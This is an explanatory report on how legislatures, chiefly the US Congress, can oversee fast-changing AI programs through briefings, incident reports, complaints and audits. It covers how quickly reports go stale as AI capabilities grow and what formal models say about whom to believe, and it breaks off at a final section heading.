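# How Legislators Can Oversee Fast-Moving AI Programs: Briefings, Incident Reports, Complaints and Audits

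## How a legislature learns what its government is doing

In legislative oversight, a legislature checks how the bodies it funds or regulates use their powers. In the United States the practice is nearly as old as Congress. After a coalition of American Indian tribes defeated General Arthur St. Clair's troops in November 1791, the House of Representatives set up a special committee, called the general and the Secretary of War to testify, and asked President Washington's administration for its papers. Washington cooperated but held that a president may refuse to release papers whose disclosure would injure the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their staff, his response set two lasting precedents, that presidents normally comply with requests from Congress and that they sometimes claim a right not to.

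St. Clair's battle was over by the time the House investigated it. A legislature that funds or regulates artificial intelligence (AI) has a harder task, because the systems can change while an official is still writing a report on them.

### Why legislators know less than the people they oversee

Legislators delegate because they cannot do the work themselves. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, Congress left it to the Environmental Protection Agency to design the tests that show whether a chemical is harmful, and then to write the rule that restricts it. Congress did the same with military AI in December 2025, when it ordered the Department of Defense to write a framework for assessing AI models but set no minimum level of performance. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, find that choice understandable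 up to a point, because statutory standards can go out of date quickly and are hard to adjust.

When a legislature delegates work, the officials who do it come to know more about it than the legislators who ordered it. The sociologist Max Weber thought officials would guard this advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret, and many later scholars concluded that to delegate is to abdicate. Others replied that legislators have ample means to discipline officials because they screen them, set their budgets and limit their authority. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, the political scientists Lupia and McCubbins (1994) object that both sides assume their conclusions. They argue that a legislature that can still reward and punish officials abdicates anyway if the officials have so much hidden knowledge about the effects of their actions that legislators cannot tell helpful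 actions from harmful ones. Whether delegation works therefore depends on what legislators can find out.

### Three sources of information

Lupia and McCubbins list three ways a legislator can learn what officials are doing. She can observe them directly, rely on their own reports, or listen to a third party who knows the matter and is willing to talk.

Each way of learning what officials are doing has a serious drawback. A legislator who looks for herself spends time and effort she could use on something else, and she undoes the division of labor that made delegation attractive. The officials are the most likely to have the information, but they may also be the most reluctant to share it. A third party saves her the effort of looking, but he has his own interests and may misrepresent what the officials did to pursue them. If looking directly takes too much time and both the officials and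 the third party have reason to mislead her, she can remain uninformed however many reports she receives, unless something makes the reports believable, such as a penalty for lying or a good chance that someone will check.

Ten years earlier, McCubbins and another political scientist, Thomas Schwartz, had sorted oversight differently, by who acts first. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature or its staff looks for problems by sampling what agencies do, partly to catch violations and partly to discourage them. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the yearly hearings at which appropriations subcommittees question agency heads about their budgets. In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of straying from the legislature's goals and seek a remedy, then waits for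 them to act. McCubbins and Schwartz thought fire-alarm oversight was more efficient. Police-patrol oversight misses problems outside the sample, and fire-alarm oversight works only if somebody can see a problem and cares enough to report it.

Lupia and McCubbins later broadened "fire alarm" to include an agency's reports on itself. The original, narrower meaning is more useful for comparing ways of reporting, because an agency describing its own work has different motives from a customer or competitor complaining about it.

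### Who does the looking in Washington

Congress does most of its oversight through committees, each responsible for certain subjects. A committee can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, but an individual member cannot. House rules require each standing committee to hold a hearing on waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement in its programs at least once every 120 days. Because the rules divide the work by subject, not by agency, several committees may oversee the same department, and they do not always talk to one another. A House panel complained in 1974 that committees seldom shared their findings in time. Oversight of AI is prone to the same problem because AI touches defense, commerce and science.

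The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor. Congress created it in 1921, outside the executive branch. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single fifteen-year term, longer than any president can serve. Congress requests most of GAO's reviews or requires them by statute. GAO can go to court to get an agency's records.

Under a 1978 act and some later statutes, more than 70 federal bodies have an internal inspector general. The inspector general's staff audit and investigate the body's programs, can demand documents, and take complaints from its employees. Twice a year, each inspector general reports to the head of the agency, who must pass the report to Congress unaltered within 30 days. In a post for the Federalist Society, an organization of conservative and libertarian lawyers, a researcher argues that Congress largely reduced its own investigative workload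 by creating these offices, which have far more staff and resources than its committees.

The independence of inspectors general has limits that matter for AI. The heads of eight agencies, including the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the Central Intelligence Agency, may stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security or for a few other reasons. A president who wants to remove an inspector general must give Congress the reasons 30 days in advance, but in 2025 President Trump removed a number of them without that notice.

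The fourth institution is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law in which Congress sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending, though separate appropriations acts provide the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the president sends a budget request around the first Monday in February, the armed services committees of the House and Senate hold hearings and draft their bills in the spring, and negotiators try to finish before the fiscal year begins on October 1. They often miss that date. The president signed the fiscal 2026 act on December 18, 2025, 78 days into the fiscal year by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. But by fiscal 2025 the act had passed 64 years in a row, so legislators with AI proposals try to attach them to it. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation,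 and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the annual defense bill. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act.

### Four channels

Information about a program can reach these people in four main ways.

| Channel | Who sends it | Who receives it | What triggers it | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
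| Milestone briefing | The body that runs the program | The committees named in the statute | The program reaches a set stage or threshold | The body's own account |
| Incident report | The body where the failure happened | A regulator, a committee or both | A defined kind of failure or near miss | The body's own account |
| Complaint | An insider, competitor, customer or advocacy group | Any member, committee, inspector general or journalist | The sender's decision to speak | A third party |
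| Audit | An examiner from outside the body or independent of its managers | Legislators, the body itself and usually the public | A request, a legal duty or the examiner's choice | Direct looking, by proxy |

Section 1533 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026 requires **milestone briefings**. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up a team from several parts of the department to assess the AI models it uses, and required a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of each significant milestone in the section. The first milestone was the creation of the team, due by June 1, 2026. The assessment framework is due a year after that, and the assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. Unlike an annual report, which is due whether or not anything has happened, a milestone briefing follows a specific event, though the department still decides what to put in it.

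One kind of **incident report** that reaches Congress is the "seven-day letter". An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it immediately to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments but not change the text. The inspector general judges what counts as flagrant, so the trigger is looser than a list of named failures would be. Section 1061 of the same NDAA gives the department 30 days to tell the defense committees when it has waived its review policy for an autonomous weapon, but that notice is not an incident report because it covers the department's own decision, not a failure.

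**Complaints** usually start small. Someone whose benefit payment has not arrived writes to her representative, whose staff take the matter up with the agency. Congressional offices call this casework, and if enough similar letters come in, the staff may discover a fault in the program. Other complaints draw national attention. In 2014 CNN and other outlets reported long waits for care at some veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. The department's inspector general examined the allegations, members of both parties opened investigations, and Congress passed a law the same year. As this case shows, press reports can lead to audits. Federal employees who report problems have some legal protection. They have had a statutory right to give information to Congress since 1912, and a 1989 act forbids agencies to retaliate against those who disclose lawbreaking, gross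 mismanagement or waste.

An **audit** is an examination of records, systems or results by someone outside the body being examined. GAO conducted one such review from November 2024 to September 2025 on the Comptroller General's own authority. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten executive branch groups that have a role in overseeing AI. The auditors aimed to describe these requirements, not to test whether any AI system worked. Officials at the White House budget and science policy offices declined to meet the auditors, although the science office commented in writing. Two months into the review, President Trump revoked an executive order that had contained over 100 AI requirements for agencies.

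### What legislators can do with what they learn

Auditors can recommend changes but cannot require them. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 agencies had carried out four. Inspectors general also cannot correct the problems they find. Any further step is up to legislators, and stronger steps require more of them to agree.

A single member can request information by letter, as Senator Jim Banks did in March 2026 when he asked the Secretary of Defense for a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for a new committee on advanced AI. A hearing requires the support of a committee, or at least its chair, but it puts officials on the record in public.

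Limiting funds takes an act of Congress, but legislators can set conditions for releasing the money in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes one such condition in section 1509, which restricts funds for a Pentagon command-and-control program until the Secretary supplies a framework for guiding the program's investments and measuring its progress.

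Legislators can also change the law, as they did in section 1532, which bars the Pentagon, with some waivers, from using AI systems made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Until the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, one chamber or even one committee could use it to block an executive action. Congress now formally needs a new statute, which the president must sign or both chambers must pass over a veto. Committees still bargain for informal promises that an agency will not go ahead without their consent, and officials who need next year's funding have reason to keep those promises.

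### How parliamentary systems differ

Most research on these channels concerns the US Congress, whose members face an executive they did not choose. In a parliamentary system, the government stays in office only while it keeps the confidence of parliament. British ministers sit in Parliament and answer questions there in person and in writing, so members can get the government's account without waiting for a scheduled report. Audit works much as it does in Washington. The National Audit Office examines public spending, and the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons, which by convention has an opposition chair, questions officials on the findings. The larger difference is that a government with a majority seldom loses a vote on money or legislation, so a critical committee has to rely on publicity and ministers' discomfort. Some parliaments give the minority a power of its own,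 as in Germany, where a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry.

### Two things called "AI programs"

The phrase "AI programs" covers two things a legislature may oversee. One is the government's own use and development of AI. GAO reported in December 2023 that agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, in inventories with gaps and errors. Briefings, incident reports, complaints and audits already exist in some form for these programs, because the agencies running them answer to committees and to GAO, usually have an inspector general, and employ people whom whistleblower laws protect.

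The other is the work of private companies, especially the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Committees can call their executives to hearings and subpoena their documents, and the Congressional Research Service considers the lessons of its manual generally applicable to private bodies. But a company has no inspector general who must report to Congress, GAO audits government agencies, and the laws of 1912 and 1989 protect federal employees. Regular information from a developer therefore depends on laws, such as the reporting requirements California and New York have enacted for frontier AI, or on the terms of a contract with a government agency.

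The government buys some of its AI models from private companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly disputed the terms of a contract. The framework that Congress ordered in section 1533 will apply to models that the department uses, whoever built them. A legislator who asks the department how such a model behaves may get an answer based in part on what the seller told it.

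## How old a report is when it arrives

Even a complete and honest answer from the department describes the past, and the model may have changed by the time a legislator relies on it. The age of information is the time between the state of affairs a report describes and the moment someone relies on the report. For scheduled reports, it depends on two numbers, both in months. T is the reporting cycle, the interval between consecutive reports on the same matter. L is the time officials need to gather the figures, write the text, get it approved and deliver it.

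### From age to error

If an agency describes its AI systems as they stood on December 31 and takes three months to write the report, the contents are three months old when the report arrives at the end of March. If the report is annual, they are fifteen months old when the next one replaces it. In general, if a report takes L months to prepare and a new one arrives every T months, the information in the latest report is between L and L + T months old. A legislator who opens it on a random day finds information that is L + T/2 months old on average, which is nine months for this agency.

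How much a report's age matters depends on how fast its subject changes. A capability that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(A/D) in A months. If the doubling time is three months, the capability has already doubled when an annual report arrives three months old. It has grown eightfold by the time the report reaches its average age of nine months, and 32-fold by 15 months, just before the next report. A quarterly report that takes one month to prepare is between one and four months old, 2.5 on average, and the capability grows about 1.8-fold in 2.5 months.

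The factor at a report's average age is lower than the average factor over the whole cycle, because most of the growth comes late in the cycle. For the annual report, the factor is 8 at the average age but nearly 11 when averaged over all the days of the year. For the quarterly report, the difference is negligible.

A notice sent 30 days after an event has the lowest factor, about 1.3. But the 30 days start only when somebody recognizes the event. If a failure goes unnoticed for six months, the notice describes something seven months old, and the factor is five. A committee that receives no notice cannot tell whether an event went unrecognized or none occurred.

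### What the 2026 measurements measure

The three-month doubling time comes from a narrow test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight research problems of the kind AI developers work on, such as curating training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same limits. A model that reached the best expert's score with half the computing time counted as twice as efficient. By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months).

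Jaffe and Sherburn also found a much slower trend in the same runs. When they compared how good the final results were, ignoring how much computing each model had used, they found a doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold if each further gain in score takes more computing than the last, because a model that ends up only somewhat better will then pass the expert's old score much sooner. Legislators should use the fast trend to judge how much research a laboratory gets out of its chips, and the slow one to judge how good the results are.

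The test may overstate how well the models would do in real research. Its problems come with a quick, clean score, which is rare in practice, and the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of both models they tried fell by a similar proportion, about half. Because the drops were similar, this is not evidence that the growth is slower in messier conditions.

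The research group Epoch AI tracks general ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the top score has risen by 14 points a year. The index rises in a straight line, so the doubling formula does not apply to it. Nine months add 10.5 points, a little less than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026. It is hard to say what such a gap means for any particular use, because a point near 160 may not be worth the same as a point near 140. Jaffe and Sherburn found that since December 2025 each 4.6-point rise in the index had coincided with a doubling of experimental efficiency. At that rate, 10.5 points correspond to nearly fivefold growth in efficiency, so the same models can show linear growth on the index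 and exponential growth in efficiency.

Nine models in turn took the top place in Epoch's index in the year to June 9, 2026, so by a rough count, an annual report that is of average age predates about seven of them.

A third kind of evidence comes from inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its AI agents completed 23% in March and 46% in October. A committee relying on the March figure in October would have thought the agents half as successful as they were. Success also varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks of checking on training runs but failed three quarters of the harder coding tasks. A success rate of 46% can double only once more, so this figure cannot support a long extrapolation.

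METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known doubling time. It tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated that this doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. A more recent article, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives four months. Even a firm doubling time would need careful reading, because equal multiples are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold steps.

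The table applies these rates to the three reporting schedules. The figures in parentheses are for the last day before the next report.

| Report | Age in months | Efficiency in choosing experiments (doubles every 3 months) | Length of task (doubles every 7 months) | Quality of final result (doubles every 14.6 months) | Epoch index (14 points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, three months' preparation | 9 (15) | 8-fold (32) | 2.4-fold (4.4) | 1.5-fold (2.0) | 10.5 points (17.5) |
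| Quarterly, one month's preparation | 2.5 (4) | 1.8-fold (2.5) | 1.3-fold (1.5) | 1.1-fold (1.2) | 2.9 points (4.7) |
| Notice 30 days after an event | 1 | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.05-fold | 1.2 points |

An annual report is tolerable for many purposes by the slowest measure, but by the fastest it is close to useless as a description of the present.

Some critics think the fast measures mislead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. METR's newest tests suggest the same problem for work that calls for judgment. Its staff asked models to design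 new evaluations and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of the results useful.

All these rates describe the best models on the market, which is another reason for caution in applying them to government. If an office still runs last year's model, its program changes when the office upgrades, and a report on the program may stay accurate until then.

### When the pace itself changes

A legislator could correct an old figure herself if the growth rate were steady and well measured. But Jaffe and Sherburn's interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so nine months of growth could be anything from 3.5-fold to 39-fold. The rate can also change. They found a doubling every 14 months before December 2025. Someone who projected that trend nine months ahead would have expected about 1.6-fold growth, while the newer trend gives eightfold under the same reporting schedule.

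METR has looked for a change of pace inside one company, Anthropic, with mixed success in showing its evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main finding that capabilities there are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the speed-up could compound, since faster research produces better AI systems that speed up research again. In the formula, doubling the pace halves D, which squares the growth factor, so a capability that would have tripled between two reports grows ninefold instead.

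Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. A legislator who wants to adjust old figures for growth therefore depends on the company being overseen for both the figures and the growth rate.

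### The legislature's own delay

A report keeps aging after someone reads it. If a report is A months old when legislators read it and they need R months to act, its information is A + R months old when the action takes effect. Total growth over that time is the product of the growth factors for the two periods.

The defense bill shows how large R can be. A fact that a committee learned at a hearing in April 2025 would have been eight months old when the president signed the act that December. With a three-month doubling time, eight months means about sixfold growth. Information from an average annual report would be 17 months old by then and off by a factor of about 50. Even information from a prompt 30-day notice would be nine months old, with Congress accounting for eight of those months. Officials then need time to carry out the law. The Pentagon has two years to finish its first assessments,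 and Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year.

Faster reporting therefore helps legislators most when they can respond without a new statute. A letter takes days, and a hearing takes several weeks. If Congress has already attached a condition to a program's funding, as it did with the Pentagon's command-and-control program, it doesn't need to vote again when the report arrives.

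Reports are also more useful when they arrive just as legislators begin drafting their bills. The average age of L + T/2 assumes that decisions fall evenly over the year, but legislators know when they will draft. An annual report that takes three months to prepare and arrives as drafting begins is three months old instead of nine. At the fastest rate, this cuts the error from eightfold to twofold without any extra reports. The Pentagon committee on advanced AI must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, which is about the right time because the budget request normally arrives shortly afterward.

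### Reports that nobody reads

The calculation so far assumes that a legislator relies on the latest report, but in practice she relies on the last one that she or her staff read. If they read every fourth quarterly report, the effective reporting cycle is twelve months, and the average age rises from 2.5 months to seven. That is only two months less than for the annual report, and the difference is entirely due to the shorter preparation time.

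Irregular reading is worse. Suppose the staff have a one-in-four chance of reading each quarterly report, depending on what else is happening that week. On a random day, they will on average have missed three reports since the last one they read, and their information will be 11.5 months old. An annual report that they always read would keep them more up to date.

Shortening L can make reports less accurate, because officials who must deliver in a month have less time to check figures and their superiors have less time to correct them. Outside examiners need even longer. GAO's review of AI requirements, for example, took ten months.

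### Which decisions tolerate old information

The formula can be rearranged to show how old information can safely be. If a decision would stay the same until a capability had grown k-fold, the information behind it can be up to D × log₂(k) months old, where D is the doubling time in months. Suppose a safeguard's designers expect it to hold until models are four times as capable as those they tested. With a three-month doubling time, it should hold for six months, so a report that takes one month to prepare would have to come at least every five months. With a doubling time of 14.6 months, it should hold for more than two years, and an annual report is enough. However, k is hard to know because few safeguards come with a stated margin. A legislator could reasonably ask for one.

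Many questions don't involve a growing quantity, so an old report can still answer them. A slow, careful audit can settle whether officials spent money as Congress intended, obeyed a restriction or told a committee the truth, because these are facts about the past. Legislators can also use old reports to decide which office should be responsible for AI and whether it has enough qualified staff, since neither changes from one model to the next. An incident report stays true as an account of the incident, but over time it becomes weaker evidence that the current system would behave the same way.

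Old information is dangerous when a decision depends on what a system can do now, such as whether to allow a model in a weapon or an intelligence system, or whether a model is capable enough for a rule to apply to it. For these decisions, the test date and the model version matter as much as the result.

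## What formal models say about whom to believe

A report that reaches a committee on time may still be false. Political scientists have used formal models to work out when a legislator should believe what she hears. These models are simplified games in which the researcher decides what each player wants and knows, then derives what each will do. Most of this work dates from the 1990s and concerns Congress and ordinary federal agencies.

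### Why legislators wait for complaints

The formal models grew out of a verbal argument. Congress seemed to put little effort into watching agencies, and some scholars called oversight its neglected function. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that a lack of "police patrols" (legislators' own routine checks) did not prove a lack of control, because legislators had good reasons to prefer "fire alarms" (complaints from citizens and interest groups).

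McCubbins later restated those reasons in *Abdication or Delegation?* A problem that a legislator finds on patrol may not bother any of her constituents, and then finding it wins her no votes. If she waits for complaints, she knows that each one matters to somebody, and she can claim credit for fixing it. She can also aim rewards and punishments at the decision that caused the complaint.

Officials who expect complaints may also behave well enough that nobody needs to complain. McCubbins cites research finding that the Federal Trade Commission shifted its mix of cases after the 1978 election changed the membership of the Senate committee responsible for it. In *A Theory of Strategic Oversight*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1995) use a model to show that an interest group can win concessions just by threatening to sound an alarm, and that agencies often moderate a proposal to gain a group's support.

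An outsider who sees no hearings and no complaints can't tell whether officials are behaving well or their conduct is hidden. She also can't tell whether legislators would respond to a complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know much more about the procedures that control agencies than about when individual legislators decide to step in, even though some of those procedures work only if they do.

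### A game with one informant

Lupia and McCubbins modeled the question of whom to believe as a game. An agency has proposed a new policy to replace the status quo. Every possible policy is a point on a line from 0 to 1, which could represent the share of an office's decisions left to AI systems. Each player has a favorite point, called an ideal point, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. The legislator knows the status quo and her own ideal point, but not where the proposal lies.

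The game has five steps:

1. Chance fixes the positions on the line, including the ideal point of an informant, which the legislator may not know.
2. The informant, who knows where the proposal lies, tells her either "better" (closer to your ideal point than the status quo) or "worse" (no closer). He may lie.
3. With probability v, a verifier shows her the proposal's true location. Otherwise she learns nothing new.
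4. She may pay to look for herself.
5. She accepts the proposal or keeps the status quo.

An informant whom the verifier catches lying incurs a penalty t, so the expected penalty for lying is t × v. The informant can be anyone who knows the facts, including an agency official, so the game covers briefings and incident reports as well as complaints. Step 4 is a form of police-patrol oversight.

Suppose the status quo is 0.5 and the legislator's ideal point is 0.3, so she prefers any proposal between 0.1 and 0.5. Let t be 0.5 and v be 0.4, which makes the expected penalty for lying 0.2. A speaker can't gain more from a lie than the distance between the proposal and the status quo, because a change in policy can't bring it closer to his ideal point by more than the size of the change. If the proposal is at 0.6, he would gain at most 0.1, so he tells the truth. When the legislator hears "better",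 she can therefore rule out every proposal between 0.5 and 0.7. But the message could still be false, because a lie about a proposal at 0.8 could gain him 0.3.

If v doubles to 0.8, the expected penalty for lying rises to 0.4, and a legislator who hears "better" can rule out everything between 0.5 and 0.9. She can also fully believe "worse", because every proposal she would like is within 0.4 of the status quo and nobody would gain enough by calling one of them worse. When v was 0.4, an informant might still have called a good proposal between 0.1 and 0.3 worse.

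To see how informative the messages are, suppose she starts out thinking every location is equally likely, which gives a 40% chance that the proposal is better. Suppose also that the informant says "better" whenever it is true and whenever lying could benefit the informant. If the verifier stays silent, "better" is true half the time when v is 0.4 and two thirds of the time when v is 0.8.

These estimates are low because they ignore that an informant whose lie is exposed by the verifier also fails to get the policy he wanted. When v is 0.4, a lie succeeds at most 60% of the time, so he gains from lying only if the proposal is more than a third of the line away from the status quo. "Better" is then true 60% of the time. When v is 0.8, he can't gain from any lie on this line, and the legislator can believe anything she hears. Doubling t would raise the expected penalty as much as doubling v,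 but only a higher v makes her more likely to see the proposal itself.

### Four reasons to believe someone

Lupia and McCubbins derive four conditions that help a legislator learn from an informant. These are penalties, verification, an informant who shares her goals, and an action that visibly cost somebody something. Except in extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are absent she learns nothing from informants and has to look for herself.

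An example in the appendix to their paper shows how relying on an informant who seems to share one's goals can fail. The legislator's ideal point is 0.5, the status quo is 0.2, and the agency proposes its own ideal point, 0.1. She doesn't know where the proposal lies. Without an informant, she accepts it, because a random point on the line is on average 0.25 away from her ideal point and the status quo is 0.3 away. This leaves her worse off. Now suppose she has an informant who she thinks has an 80% chance of wanting exactly what she wants, but who in fact sides with the agency. He says the proposal is better than the status quo, she accepts it, and she is again worse off. An expected penalty for lying of only 0.1 prevents this, because it cancels everything he would gain from moving policy from 0.2 to 0.1. He then says the proposal is worse, and she keeps the status quo.

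The effect of costly action is easier to see on the agency's side. If proposing a change costs an agency something, a legislator can infer that the change is big enough to be worth the cost. In the same example, a cost above 0.1 would stop the agency from proposing anything. AI weakens this inference, because when an office can switch to a new model in an afternoon, the switch reveals very little about whether the change is trivial or very large.

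Complaints are also more believable when making them is risky. An employee who risks her job to speak shows at least that the matter is important to her. Laws that protect such employees reduce that risk, so they should bring more complaints, each a little less convincing. That looks worthwhile if a verifier can sort the complaints, but doubtful otherwise.

### Whose complaints arrive

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, questions where Lupia and McCubbins place the informants' preferences. In a case they use to develop the model, the interest groups want something between what Congress wants and what the agency wants. Bawn thinks that in regulation the groups' preferences are usually more extreme than those of Congress or the agency, because the groups that speak up are the ones that stand to gain or lose most, while Congress and agencies have to balance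 such groups against one another. Legislators also tend to know what these groups want.

In the worked example, a group with an ideal point of 0 would compare the proposal with the status quo as the legislator does unless the proposal lies below 0.1, so she can believe it nine times out of ten even if it faces no penalty for lying. A group with an ideal point of 1 agrees with her only about proposals below 0.1. Both groups are more extreme than she is, so the important difference between them is which side of the status quo they are on.

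Informants also differ in what they notice and what they choose to report. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call them "sentinels" and review two ways they mislead. Some are biased in what they complain about. Students complain to the professor when a teaching assistant grades them too low but not when he grades them too high, and people complain when a government office denies them a benefit but not when it grants one. Other sentinels cry wolf. A judge who dissents can alert a higher court to a bad decision, but if her views are too extreme, she will dissent over minor matters and the higher court will start to ignore her.

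Biased complaints are a particular problem for AI. Users have reason to complain when a model refuses to help them, but not when it helps them do something it should have refused, and any victims may never learn that a model was involved. A legislator who judges safeguards by the complaints she receives will tend to think they are too strict.

Cameron and Gordon study elections, where activists and rival candidates tell voters about an incumbent's failings. They find that a rival's alarm can be very informative, but only if voters can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls it fake and voters often ignore it. In AI, the nearest equivalent to a rival candidate is a competing developer. Competitors understand the technology and would gain from exposing one another, but a committee that can't check their accusations has reason to treat them as sales talk.

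One-sided information can distort oversight. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) models a politician who knows less than the agency and relies on signals from the media, interest groups and constituents. If those signals favor one kind of error, so does her rule for intervening. A companion paper, *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (1996), offers this as an explanation of why American regulators seem to overreact to dramatic accidents. Crude signals and simple oversight tools, applied to a complicated subject, are enough to make an agency's decisions biased and inconsistent, without the usual assumption that people misjudge small probabilities.

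An AI regulator could be biased toward too much caution or too little. After a publicized failure, it would have reason to become very cautious. In quiet periods, most of the pressure comes from companies that want fewer delays, since they are organized and know what a delay costs them. Under the model, the regulator may swing between the two biases, but the model can't be used to estimate how large the swings would be.

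Officials adapt to criticism as well. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models public-spirited officials who dislike criticism, and finds that they make inefficient decisions to keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, describes a choice between monitors inside an agency, who are biased against the people it serves, and monitors outside it, who make officials worry too much about investigations.

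### Hearings as messages to officials

Legislators also need officials to believe them. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* models a hearing as a message from a committee to an agency that doesn't know whether the committee cares enough to draft and pass a bill overruling it. Hearings take members' time away from other work, so holding one can show that they care. In one kind of outcome, determined and half-hearted committees behave alike, so the agency learns nothing. In the other, the agency can tell some committees apart, but it still sometimes offers a compromise that the committee rejects.

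*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) similarly treats oversight as a series of actions that serve as both symbol and signal. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, hearings get their force from the threat of legislation, so a committee's decision to hold one depends on whether that threat is credible. The threat is less credible when a program can change several times before a bill passes, but conditions already attached to the program's money do not have this weakness.

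### When several committees could look

Most of these models have a single legislator, but several committees usually share responsibility for AI. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two overseers who want the same thing from an agency. Either can pay for a check, which succeeds with some probability, and both see the result. Because each overseer bears the whole cost of its own check but shares the benefit, for some costs they check less than would be best for them jointly.

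A better method of checking can leave two committees less likely to learn the truth. Suppose that knowing the truth is worth 10 points to each committee, and that a check costs 2.4 points and succeeds half the time. If one committee is already checking, the other can raise the chance that they learn the truth from 50% to 75%. That is worth 2.5 points to it, so both committees check. If a better method succeeds 62% of the time, a second check adds slightly less than 24 percentage points. That is worth less than 2.4 points, so one committee stops. The chance that they learn the truth falls from 75% to 62%, and their combined gain, after costs, falls from 10.2 points to 10.0.

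In 1974 a House panel complained, fairly, that committees did not share their findings. In this model, though, sharing tempts each committee to wait for the others to check. Gailmard allows that members can also win publicity by crusading against waste, and no other committee shares in it. This private reward may be enough to make them check, though it steers them toward subjects that attract cameras.

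### Predictions for the four channels

None of these researchers compared briefings, incident reports, complaints and audits with one another. The table applies the logic of each model to them.

| Model | Milestone briefing | Incident report | Complaint | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupia and McCubbins | Believable if someone is likely to check it and a false account has a price | The same, but someone must also check for missing reports | Believable if the sender took a risk, shares the legislator's goals or fears exposure | Acts as the verifier for the other three |
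| Cameron and Gordon | Favors steps that look good over results that come later | Useful if outsiders can check it cheaply | Biased toward harms that the sender notices and minds | Provides the cheap check that complaints need |
| Hopenhayn and Lohmann | Has little influence unless outside cues support it | Makes the regulator too cautious if only dramatic failures count | Tilts control toward whichever side complains | Reduces the tilt by adding detail |
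| Leaver | Leaves out whatever would start an argument | Tempts officials to avoid the definition of an incident | Wins concessions for the loudest group | Leads officials to choose what is easy to defend |
| Gailmard | Several committees receive it, and each leaves the reading to another | The same | Suffers less, because a member gets personal credit for helping a constituent | Too few committees ask for one |

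The briefings entry in the Cameron and Gordon row comes from earlier work that they review. When people can see what officials do but the consequences are slow or obscure, officials may do what looks good today even if they know it won't work. Many milestones are actions of this kind. The first one in section 1533 is the creation of a team. A committee can quickly confirm that the team exists, but finding out whether its assessments are any good will take years.

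The models of hearings don't appear in the table because they make the same prediction for every channel. They predict that officials will take a report more seriously if legislators follow it with an action that takes effort.

### Assumptions that AI strains

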